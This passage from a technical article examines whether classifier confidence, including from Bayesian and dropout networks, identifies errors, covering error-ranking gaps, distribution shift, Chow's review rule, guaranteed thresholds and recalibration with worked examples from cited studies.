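ResNet18's results for FaceSwap are the most worrying. The network classified about 82% of these fakes as real, yet its average entropy was only slightly higher than for Face2Face, where it detected 91% of the fakes. If the entropies are in natural-logarithm units, 0.193 is the entropy of an answer given with 95% confidence. The average entropy would have given a user almost no warning that the detector was missing most FaceSwap fakes.

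The figures in the table only weakly support Kose and colleagues' description of the correlation between uncertainty and performance on unseen programs as strong. Across the five programs, the correlation between accuracy and average entropy is −0.52 for ResNet18, −0.81 for FakeCatcher and −0.42 for the motion detector. None of these is significant at the 5% level, which with five points requires a correlation beyond about ±0.88. FakeCatcher's correlation also depends heavily on the Deepfakes program, for which it had by far its highest accuracy and lowest entropy.

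These averages don't show whether entropy tends to be higher for mistakes than for correct answers within each set of fakes. The study plots accuracy against the share of cases retained, which helps answer that question, but it reports no error-detection AUROC. Even good ranking would help little with FaceSwap, where most of the answers were wrong.

Disagreement between samples can also stay low when a network fails completely. Kose and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on ResNet18, using fakes from NeuralTextures. With 30% of the network's units switched off, accuracy was 97.2% and the average variance of the sampled outputs was 0.026. With 50% switched off, accuracy fell to 50.3%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of real and fake videos, but the variance rose only to 0.030. Anyone who wants to use variance as a warning therefore has to check it against labelled cases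 for each new network.

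## What does it mean when the distributions overlap?

Some overlap is unavoidable even in a calibrated model, but the distributions may overlap more than they have to. The right response depends on the cause. More training data can help a model that has not yet learned its task, but not if the inputs are ambiguous. If the reference labels are wrong, the model may not need to change.

### The gap to perfect ordering

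Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every right answer above every mistake. Let a be the accuracy on all cases and c the coverage, which is the fraction of cases accepted. When c is at most a, the ideal classifier accepts only right answers, so its accuracy on the accepted cases is 1. Above that, it must also accept mistakes, and its accuracy falls to a/c. The gap at coverage c is the ideal classifier's accuracy on the accepted cases minus the real one's.

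In the 1,000-case example, a is 0.825. At a coverage of 0.8, the model answers the 800 cases where its confidence is at least 0.7 and gets 705 of them right, or 88.1%. With perfect ordering, it would get all 800 right, so the gap is 11.9 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- **Label noise:** mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases, because the input does not settle the label.
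- **Approximation:** the further mistakes that the real classifier makes on those cases.
- **Ranking:** the accuracy lost because the classifier accepts some answers that are less likely to be right than others it leaves out.
- **Sampling:** chance variation in the test, which halves when the number of cases quadruples.
- **Training and shift:** the effects of training that stops short of the best weights, and of data that differ from the training data.

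The terms in this error budget overlap, so their sum is only an upper limit on the gap. Suppose a two-class model gives 1,000 answers the same confidence of 0.7, but half of them have a true probability of 0.8 of being right and the other half 0.6. If it answers 500 cases chosen at random, it gets 350 right, a gap of 30 points from perfect accuracy. Label noise among those 500 answers accounts for all 30 points. The ranking term adds another 10, because choosing the better half would give 400 right answers, so the bound is 40 points when the gap is 30. The terms are useful as a checklist of causes, but they do not show how much of the gap each cause explains.

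Rabanser and Papernot also tested what changes the ranking, using three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved the networks' calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful images during training, slightly improved calibration and slightly narrowed the gap. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most.

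Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence only when there are three or more classes, because the scaled confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In one constructed example, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers one case's confidence from 0.58 to 0.41 and another's from 0.51 to 0.43, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot expect few such reversals in practice.

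### Ambiguous inputs, wrong labels and weak models

An ambiguous input fits more than one label. The predicted probabilities of correct and mistaken classifications overlap on such inputs because the network classifies some equally ambiguous cases correctly and others incorrectly. Signs of this cause are that experts who label the cases independently disagree and that better models do not remove the overlap.

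Rabanser and Papernot created ambiguity with synthetic points in two interleaving crescents, one for each class. As they added noise, the crescents overlapped more and the classifier's accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal. Similarly, they found that on photographs that several people had labelled, accuracy was lower when the labels were noisier. But people may disagree because a photograph is ambiguous or because some of them are careless, so this result can't be used to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of wrong labels.

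Wrong reference labels make right answers look like mistakes. Suppose a two-class model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and has an error-detection AUROC of 0.90, but a random 2% of the reference labels are wrong. About 19 right answers then count as mistakes, and one real mistake counts as right. Those 19 make up 28% of the 68 recorded mistakes. Because they have the confidence typical of right answers, the measured AUROC drops to 0.79. The drop is largest for accurate models, because mislabeled right answers make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes.

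The sign of wrong labels is that many confident predictions recorded as mistakes turn out to be right when someone rechecks them. The chest X-ray study probably contains such cases. At the hospital that supplied the training data, software produced the reference labels by searching radiologists' reports, and 64% of one network's flags counted as wrong. At Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, panels of radiologists agreed on the labels, and the share was 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think some of the supposed false positives at the first hospital are real findings that the labels missed. Differences between the patients could also explain part of the contrast.

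A model that is too weak for its task cannot represent the distinction between the classes, so it gives similar confidence to cases that a better model would separate. People agree on the labels for these cases, and a stronger model trained on the same data separates its right and wrong answers better. Logistic regression, for example, can only draw a straight line between the two crescents, which puts their tips on the wrong side however little noise there is. A small neural network came closer to perfect ordering, as did larger networks compared with smaller ones on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car. Rabanser and Papernot caution that a larger network usually improves its ranking along with its accuracy, so one cannot credit the gain to a single term.

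A stronger classifier will not help if an earlier processing step has removed the information it needs. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026), a Bayesian detector of fake user profiles did no better than chance because its inputs no longer contained the signal, although a simple comparison of the raw profiles still detected it.

### Poor approximations and unsuitable priors

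A Bayesian neural network may also be confident in its mistakes because the approximation misses disagreement between weight settings or because the prior is unsuitable. A user can test for these causes by changing the inference method or the prior, with the same training data and network design, and checking whether the separation between the distributions changes.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, found a difference of this kind in the two-crescent problem. They gave small networks each point's position and noise level as separate inputs, then raised the noise above its training level. The predictive entropy should have risen too, but it barely changed with Monte Carlo dropout or with DropConnect, which switches off single weights instead of whole units. It changed clearly with ensembles and with Flipout, a form of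 variational inference. This is a toy problem, but the result shows that a flat response to bad inputs can come from the approximation.

Silvestro and Andermann (2020) varied the prior in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior rather than from a simpler approximation of it. They trained small networks to classify wines, influenza viruses, simulated data and handwritten digits, leaving out some classes each time. Then they counted how often a network assigned a case from an unknown class to a known one with a probability above 0.95.

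This rate of confident mistakes varied about twofold between priors for the simulated data and the digits, and by orders of magnitude for the viruses. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, did best for the viruses. A Cauchy prior, which has heavy tails, did best for the simulated data, and a normal prior did best for the digits. The prior also mattered for familiar classes. On the digits, the Laplace prior led to about a quarter as many confident mistakes as a uniform prior, although accuracy varied by only 3 to 4 percentage points across all the priors.

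The priors ranked differently on familiar classes than on unknown ones, so a developer cannot choose a prior for unknown classes by testing on familiar data alone. Silvestro and Andermann also ran Monte Carlo dropout on networks of the same design. The dropout networks made confident mistakes on unknown classes at least three times as often as the Bayesian networks did, and the difference was much larger for the wines and viruses. These networks all had at most 20 units in a layer, and the results may not apply to large ones.

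### Evidence counted twice

Graphical Bayesian networks have a different weakness, which is that the graph may treat two variables as independent when they are not. Naive Bayes, for example, assumes that all features are independent once the class is known, so it multiplies their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in the positive class than in the negative one.

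Suppose that the two classes are equally common and a blood test result has a likelihood ratio of 4. The result raises the odds of the positive class from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the records contain the same result twice under different names, the second copy adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies by 4 again and gets odds of 16:1, a probability of 0.94. A third copy would raise the probability to 0.98, with odds of 64:1. If the result instead has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which favors the negative class, a second copy lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.20 to 0.06. Two different tests that measure nearly the same thing have a similar but weaker effect.

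If every patient had only this one duplicated result, the model would be overconfident, but its answers would stay in the right order. Double counting disrupts that order when it affects only some cases. The table compares 100 patients who have the duplicated result with 100 who have a different result, which has a likelihood ratio of 9 and is counted once.

| Evidence | Right answers | Mistakes | True probability | Naive Bayes probability |
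|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 4, counted twice | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Ratio of 9, counted once | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The error-detection AUROC is 0.60 with the true probabilities but 0.40, worse than chance, with the naive Bayes probabilities, because naive Bayes gives the less reliable group higher probabilities. Recalibration that preserves the ranking of the answers cannot fix this.

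Double counting can also cause mistakes. If the patient with the duplicated result has another, independent result with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, the true odds are 4:5, a probability of 0.44, so the patient should be classified as negative. Naive Bayes calculates odds of 16:5 and classifies the patient as positive with a confidence of 0.76.

If probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and some variables remain strongly correlated among cases of the same class, the two signs together suggest that the network is double-counting evidence. The naive Bayes classifier of handwritten digits, with its confident false positives for the digit 5, is a likely example. Sampling the probability tables does not reveal the fault, because every sample contains the same double count.

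### Data unlike the training data

A network's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the classes, and that distance is a poor indicator of whether the training data included similar cases. Mistakes can therefore have high confidence under distribution shift. The usual sign is that confidence separates right and wrong answers well on held-out data from the original source but less well on data from the new source. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to perfect ordering widened as they rotated, sheared or moved the crescents, as they damaged photographs more severely, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from another hospital.

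Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) studied the mechanism in *Calibrated and uncertain?* using artificial points on a plane, where they knew the true probability of each class at every location. Four of the six methods they compared use neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss function meant to preserve disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs its own uncertainty. The other two are a Gaussian process, which infers a smooth function directly rather than network weights, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models where the points of each class lie.

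All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were common, within roughly 20 to 30 units of the centre. The researchers then tested points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away. The neural methods gave most of these points a probability close to 1, with almost no spread. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture model also started near 0.5 but moved towards 1 as the training set grew, perhaps because of numerical errors.

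Grefsrud and colleagues attribute the neural results to the networks being piecewise linear. Far from the data, only one linear piece applies, so the raw output keeps growing with distance and the softmax turns it into near-certainty. Every member of an ensemble behaves this way, so averaging does not necessarily help.

High confidence far from the data was sometimes accurate. In one of the two main datasets, the true probability there was also close to the networks' extreme values, and the Gaussian process, whose probabilities were less extreme, was less well calibrated in that region. But the networks were extrapolating without evidence. When both classes had the same distribution, so that the true probability was 0.5 everywhere, dropout and both kinds of ensemble gave distant points probabilities that varied widely with the direction and the training settings. The study did not include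 variational inference or the Laplace approximation.

McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025) report a more favourable result in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*. They used variational inference to train Bayesian neural networks on some classes of an image collection, such as seven of the ten in CIFAR-10, and also tested them on the classes left out. Average confidence was consistently lower for these unknown classes, and a cut-off of 0.70 separated their averages from those of the known classes. For one picture of a ship, an unknown class, no label reached a probability of 0.6.

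However, McDougall and colleagues designed the network by hand to make this difference as large as possible. Adding dropout layers, for example, lowered confidence by 1 to 3% for known classes and by 7 to 8% for unknown ones. The difference may be smaller for unknown classes that weren't used in the design. Class averages also don't show how many individual images from unknown classes had a confidence above 0.70, and the study reports no error-detection AUROC.

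The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of shift. Photographs of an unknown class share shapes and colours with the training photographs, so many probably fall between the known classes, where confidence is low. The distant points in the artificial data lie far from any boundary.

A change of hospital is a milder shift than either. The chest X-ray networks are not Bayesian, but they show that such a shift can affect thresholds more than ranking. Confidence ranked right and wrong flags about as well at the new hospitals as at the original one, and keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share of wrong flags by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. But the thresholds did not transfer to the new hospitals. One network flagged 42% of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs at the original hospital, but only about 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked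 X-rays with and without fluid fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.83, but nearly all its probabilities for the X-rays with fluid were below the threshold.

A comparison of the four outcomes for that finding would therefore include only one true positive, and someone might blame the model's ranking when the problem is a badly placed threshold. At the hospitals in Hanoi, the network's average AUROC for detecting findings rose from 0.83 to 0.89. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that cleaner labels there explain the rise. If so, the cleaner labels hid any harm from the shift.

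Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a much worse failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regressions to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, and the old classifier may then fail. They imitated such an update by adding random noise to the embeddings of test comments.

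The AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, and accuracy fell to 52%. Average confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Only 56% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, so confidence was almost useless for identifying mistakes. Monitoring average confidence would have shown a moderate decline even though the classifier was close to guessing. This happens because the noise moves cases across the boundary at random but does not bring them closer to it on average.

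At the level where the AUROC first reached 0.50, Sahoo and colleagues' formula for random noise gives a noise vector 0.8 to 0.9 times as long as the embedding itself, which is not small, although they describe it that way. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high when a classifier fails, but not that an ordinary update would make it fail.

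### Too few mistakes to tell

Apparent overlap may also be due to chance if the test set contains few mistakes. A confidence interval for the AUROC that includes both useless and useful values is a sign of this. Chapagai and colleagues had enough flags to analyse 43 combinations of network, finding and hospital. In 32 of them, confidence ranked correct flags above wrong ones better than chance. In the other 11, confidence may be uninformative or the sample may be too small, and only more labelled cases can show which is true.

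### Finding the cause

If there are enough mistakes for a clear result, four checks narrow down the cause. They are ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Check | Result | What it shows | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the observed AUROC with the value expected from the spread of confidence | They agree | The overlap is about as large as the confidences imply | Whether the inputs are ambiguous or the model fails to tell cases apart |
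| | Observed value is lower | The confidences overstate the separation | Whether labels, inference, double counting or shift is responsible |
| Relabel a sample of confident errors | Experts agree with the model | The reference labels are wrong | How common wrong labels are among less confident answers |
| | Experts disagree with one another | The inputs are ambiguous | Whether other information, such as a blood test, would settle the label |
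| | Experts confirm the reference labels | The mistakes are real | Why the model makes them |
| Improve the inference | Separation improves | The old approximation or prior was partly at fault | How much better an exact posterior would do |
| | Separation stays the same | These changes are not enough | Whether the old and new methods share a flaw |
| Train a second model to predict the errors | It ranks them better than confidence does | The inputs contain information about errors that confidence leaves out | Whether the gain will last on other data |
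| | It does no better | This model found nothing more in these features | Whether the errors are unpredictable or the second model is too weak |

The first check needs no new data. For the 200 patients in the naive Bayes table, the observed value is 0.40 and the expected value is 0.57, and this gap is a clear warning. If the observed value is lower than expected only on data from a new source, distribution shift is the likely cause.

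Agreement between the expected and observed AUROC is weaker evidence. Among the overconfident positive answers in the altered 1,000-case example, the expected AUROC is 0.65 and the observed AUROC is 0.66. Comparing them does not reveal the overconfidence, so a reliability diagram is also needed.

When relabelling, the experts should see neither the model's answer nor the old label. The sample should include some confident answers that counted as right, because a wrong label can also make a mistaken answer count as right. Correcting labels only among the recorded mistakes can raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it.

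To test whether the inference method contributes to the overlap, the analyst can replace dropout or variational inference with an ensemble of separately trained networks, or with Markov chain Monte Carlo if the network is small, and try two or three priors. If the results don't improve, the inference may still be at fault, because ensembles and dropout failed in the same way on the distant points in the artificial data. For a graphical network, the equivalent test is to connect variables that are correlated within a class and recompute the probabilities.

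The second model needs its own labelled cases, separate from those used to train the first model and those used in the final test. Its inputs can include the first model's confidence, predicted class and internal features. Rabanser and Papernot trained image-classification networks on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the chance that each answer was wrong. They then measured how much more accurate its predictions were than the first network's confidence, and how this advantage grew during training.

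On CIFAR-10 the advantage hardly grew for any method. On CIFAR-100 it grew considerably for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but not for ensembles or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, the second model added little for ensembles but more for every other method.

When a second model cannot improve on a classifier, a larger one or better features still might, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in concluding that the classifier is effectively optimal. Their plots also show the change since the first round of training, so a flat line does not mean that the second model had no advantage. And they measured the advantage by squared error, which a second model can reduce just by correcting overconfidence. Comparing the two models' error-detection AUROCs on the same test cases would show directly whether the second one ranks the mistakes better.

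## When can confidence be used to catch errors?

Even a weak ranking of mistakes can be worth using if checking takes little effort and a mistake does serious harm. But if the threshold for checking is in the wrong place, the ranking is wasted, however strong it is.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow described the standard way to set that threshold. A classifier should pass a case to a person when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. If an answer has confidence C, a mistake costs Cₑ and a review costs Cᵣ, then accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − C)·Cₑ. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

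C > 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ

If a mistake costs 10 and a review costs 2, the threshold is 0.8, and a person should review any answer with confidence below it. Accepting an answer with confidence 0.7 has an expected cost of 3, which is more than the cost of a review, while accepting one with confidence 0.9 has an expected cost of only 1. The 1,000-case example shows how much this rule saves.

| Policy | Reviews | Mistakes left | Total cost |
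|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 175 | 1,750 |
| Review every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Review answers below 0.8 | 400 | 35 | 1,150 |

These totals hold only if reviewers are always right. If they err in 5% of cases, the expected cost of a review is 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5, and the threshold drops to 0.75. Reviewers may err more often than usual on the cases they receive, because experts often disagree about low-confidence inputs.

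When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the rule gives two thresholds on p. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the usual 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a second opinion has a loss of 0.5. Accepting a positive answer has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 when p is above 0.5. Accepting a negative answer has an expected loss of 9p, which is below 0.5 when p is below about 0.056. Women whose p is between these values should get a second opinion. If a second opinion has a loss above 0.9, nobody should get one, because choosing the answer with the lower expected loss never gives an expected loss above 0.9.

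### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Chow's rule compares the confidence itself with a cost, so it needs calibrated confidence. Suppose the model in the 1,000-case example gave confidences of 0.82, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.99 instead of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. The order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, would be the same. But every confidence would be above 0.8, so nobody would review any answers, and the cost would rise from 1,150 to 1,750.

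Underconfidence, by contrast, can send correct answers to review unnecessarily. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv imagine a share-price model that is right only 40% of the time but gives its right answers a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. An investor who acted only on the answers at 0.6 would never lose money, but one who set the threshold at 0.8 would send every answer to review.

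Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured this drawback in an audit of typed decision models. These models take a text, a question and a list of options written by the user, and return a probability for each option. The audit covered Jev, the commercial model from the Indonesian language test, and several versions of Laya, whose weights are public. In the main test, the models read requests to a digital assistant and chose the user's intention from five options.

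Brom first assumed that a mistake is as bad as ten reviews, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.9. The multilingual version of Laya was overconfident on Portuguese requests, and applying the threshold to its original probabilities gave an average loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request. Reviewing every request would have given a loss of 1, so the original probabilities helped very little. Temperature scaling reduced the loss to 0.79. When a mistake was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews, the loss was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, both worse than reviewing everything. A single temperature corrects the average overconfidence but may leave the probabilities inaccurate at the extreme confidences where such a high threshold lies.

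A user can also measure how many reviews it takes to catch one more mistake, instead of relying on calibration. Jev made 53 mistakes on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Reviewing the least confident tenth would have caught 32 of them, at about three reviews per mistake. The next tenth would have taken about six reviews per mistake, and almost no mistakes remained after that. If a mistake costs 10 and a review costs 2, catching a mistake is worth up to five reviews, so the user should review only the first tenth.

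Fitting a threshold to labelled data requires enough labelled mistakes near the threshold. Brom counted each mistake as equal to 100 reviews and used half of the Portuguese requests to find the threshold with the lowest average loss for a version of Laya fine-tuned on similar requests. On the other half, the average loss per request was equal to 0.90 reviews with that threshold and 0.59 with Chow's formula. Only a handful of mistakes had determined the fitted threshold.

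### Thresholds with a guarantee

Many organisations don't know what a mistake costs, but can name a target, such as 95% accuracy among the answers they accept without review. The obvious method, which Brom calls the point rule, is to take a labelled sample and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches 95%. Because the observed accuracy only just reaches the target, the true accuracy is close to the target and about as likely to be below it as above.

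Brom tested the rule in 190 evaluations with different models, data and targets. In each evaluation, Brom treated a set of labelled items as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample and checked its accuracy on the full set. A rule failed an evaluation if it clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the samples. The point rule failed 147 of the 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test, a method with a statistical guarantee, failed none.

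To use Learn then Test, the user starts at the highest threshold and calculates the probability that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get at least as many accepted answers right as this model did. If that probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the user tries the next lower one. The user stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the model accepts 200 labelled cases and gets ten wrong. Its observed accuracy is 95%, which satisfies the point rule. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least this well 58% of the time, so the threshold fails. With five mistakes the probability is 6.2%, which is still too high, and with four it is 2.6%, which passes. A guarantee of 95% therefore requires an observed accuracy of 98% on 200 cases, while about 96% is enough on 2,000. With fewer than 59 accepted cases, no threshold can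 pass even if every answer is right, so the user skips thresholds that accept fewer. A target of 99% raises this minimum to 299.

The fixed order is what makes the guarantee work. To end up with a bad threshold, the user must first pass the highest threshold whose true accuracy is below the target, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However many thresholds the user tries, at least 95% of calibration samples therefore lead to a threshold that meets the target. (Brom took the candidate thresholds from the calibration data instead of fixing them beforehand, so the guarantee was only approximate in the audit.)

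The price is that the model decides fewer cases alone.

| Model | Evaluations | Samples missing the target, point rule | Samples missing the target, Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, point rule | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 48% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

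When no threshold passed on a sample, that sample counted as meeting the target, because a model that accepts nothing makes no mistakes. A weak model therefore often meets the guarantee by sending nearly everything to a person.

The guarantee also covers all accepted answers together. A model could meet a target of 95% overall while its positive answers were right only 85% of the time. A clinic that wants a guarantee for positive answers needs a separate threshold for them, and at least 59 labelled positive answers above it. Brom tried a separate threshold for each of 59 predicted intentions, with about 17 labelled requests for each and a target of 99%. The point rule missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials, and a rule with a statistical margin accepted nothing.

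### When the data change

Learn then Test assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample, and small differences can break the guarantee. Brom checked thresholds on about 3,000 further requests in each of two languages, from other parts of the same collection, and the guarantee failed in two of six cases. In one of them, the fine-tuned Laya missed a 99% target in 30% of the samples, although its accuracy had fallen only from 97.5% to 96.5%.

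Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and thresholds set on clean text missed a 95% target in 9 of 12 tests. When Brom set Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to different requests in 51 other language versions of the collection, the threshold met the target in only eight versions.

Jev's calibration error stayed at 3% or less in every language, so it did not reveal this failure. In English, Jev met the target while accepting more than 99% of requests. Its accuracy on all English requests was about 96%, roughly one point above the target, and accuracy fell by more than that in most other languages. A threshold therefore needs checking on recent labelled cases from the setting where it will be used. In Brom's simulations of data that changed over time, when the model was getting worse, choosing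 a new threshold in every period met the target most often.

### Rejection in practice

Two recent medical studies used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which results to reject. *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes five neural networks that scored tissue samples for HER2, a protein whose level in a breast tumour helps doctors choose a treatment. The networks gave each sample one of four scores, from 0 to 3+. The researchers generated 256 dropout predictions for each tissue sample and combined confidence and consistency into one reliability figure. They used validation data to choose a reliability threshold for each HER2 score, then applied these thresholds to 412 new samples.

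In *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025), Goncharov, Ghosh and colleagues studied a paper-based test for Lyme disease in which a neural network reads a pattern of coloured spots. They ran the network once normally and 1,000 times with dropout, and rejected a result if the probability from the normal run differed from the average of the dropout runs by more than about 0.12.

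A graphical Bayesian network can also reject cases, without any sampling. *When in Doubt . . . Be Indecisive* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2009) gives a naive Bayes classifier two thresholds instead of one. The classifier predicts which of two broad groups of bacteria is causing a cow's mastitis, an udder infection. Laboratory results take at least three days, so the farmer must choose an antibiotic before they arrive. If the probability of the first group is at least 0.80 or below 0.30, the farmer can use an antibiotic aimed at the predicted group. Otherwise the classifier gives no answer, and the farmer uses an antibiotic that works against both groups.

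The published counts and percentages give the following results for the three studies.

| Test | Cases | Rejected | Mistakes caught | Right answers lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2, main thresholds | 412 | 48 | 24 of 79 | 24 of 333 | 80.8% | 84.9% |
| HER2, looser thresholds | 412 | 28 | 16 of 79 | 12 of 333 | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Lyme disease | 87 | 9 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 81 | 93.1% | 97.4% |
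| Mastitis | 1,202 | 846 | 256 of 275 | 590 of 927 | 77.1% | 94.7% |

In the HER2 study, half of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the reliability figure was informative. Scoring a 3+ sample as 0 could deprive a patient of an effective drug, and the figure led to the rejection of every sample with this mistake. But 55 of the 79 mistakes passed as reliable. If each mistake carries a penalty of 10 and each review a penalty of 2, the total is 646 with the main thresholds and 686 with the looser ones, compared with 790 for accepting every answer and 824 for reviewing every answer. Stricter thresholds might have reduced the total further.

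The Lyme test made only six mistakes, all missed infections. Rejection caught four of them, but the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 22% to 96%. The 87 test results came from only 29 patients, about three each, so the six mistakes may come from as few as two people. Goncharov and colleagues report that rejection raised sensitivity from 88.2% to 95.7%, but the higher figure excludes the nine rejected samples. Five of those were infected and need another test.

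Neither figure shows that the dropout samples were necessary. In the validation data for the Lyme test, the rejected results had normal probabilities between 0.24 and 0.59. Goncharov and colleagues consider this range too broad to judge reliability from the probability alone. But all these results had a confidence of 0.76 or less, so rejecting every result at or below that level could have caught the same mistakes. This might also have rejected more correct results, and counting those would show what the dropout samples added.

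The mastitis classifier was much more accurate when it classified only 30% of cases. How useful this is depends on how the other 70% are handled. The farmer can reasonably treat those cows with a broader antibiotic, but many of them would then get a broader one than they need.

Badly chosen thresholds can make the accepted answers less accurate. When van der Gaag and colleagues moved the thresholds to 0.40 and 1.00, accuracy among the accepted cases dropped to 64%. No case had a probability high enough to count as positive, so the classifier kept only its negative answers, which were the less reliable ones. At a threshold of 0.5, 62% of its negative answers were right, compared with 80% of its positive answers. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.90 gave perfect accuracy on the 15.5% of cases they accepted, or about 186 cows. Even if the researchers had fixed those thresholds in advance, 186 right answers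 in a row would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 98.4%.

### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration may be enough if a model gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers but the threshold is in the wrong place. Fixing a poor ranking requires a method that reorders the answers.

Temperature scaling can't reorder the answers of a two-class model. With two classes, the single constant T in the definition from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) simply divides the log-odds z of the positive class, so the new confidence is

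C = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T))

For any positive T, a larger |z| gives a higher C. With T = 2, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.67. Scaling preserves the order of the confidences and the predicted class at a threshold of 0.5. A clinic that rechecks the 100 least confident answers would therefore recheck the same 100 after scaling, but if it rechecks every answer below 0.8, scaling changes which ones it rechecks.

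*Safety-Flag* (2026) illustrates the distinction with six language models that judge whether content is safe. When each model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its error rate was 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points lower than on a random half. Temperature scaling improved the models' calibration but could not change these gains.

Other kinds of recalibration can reorder two-class answers. One common method also adds a constant to the log-odds, which raises confidence in one predicted class and lowers it in the other. For example, a positive answer with p = 0.8 and a negative one with p = 0.25 have confidences of 0.8 and 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds changes these to 0.71 and 0.83, which reverses their order. This can improve the pooled AUROC, but it can't reorder the positive answers, so it gives a doctor no new information about which positive results to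 doubt.

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes a more flexible method called selective scaling, for networks that label each pixel of an image. A small second network predicts from p whether each label is right. The method then applies one temperature to the labels predicted to be right and another to the rest. Suppose the second network predicts that a label with confidence 0.9 is wrong and one with confidence 0.8 is right. If the temperatures are 2 for the first label and 1 for the second, the first confidence falls to 0.75 and the second stays at 0.8. Reversing their order helps only if labels at 0.9 are less accurate than those at 0.8. Because p is the second network's only input, it can't distinguish two pixels with the same p.

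### A dispute about calibration

Two large studies disagree about whether calibration helps find mistakes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that popular calibration methods are often useless or harmful for this purpose. Most of the methods they tested change how a network learns. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels, and label smoothing trains it towards probabilities slightly below 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, mixup reduced one network's calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered its error-detection AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819.

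The published areas under the risk–coverage curves imply an error rate of about 6% in all three cases, so a change in accuracy does not explain the drop. Zhu and colleagues found that these methods lowered confidence in correct answers, bringing it closer to confidence in mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem for methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

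Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely improved the ranking, even when they chose the best temperature on the test data itself. But Galil and colleagues found that it improved the AUROC of most of the 523 ImageNet classifiers they studied.

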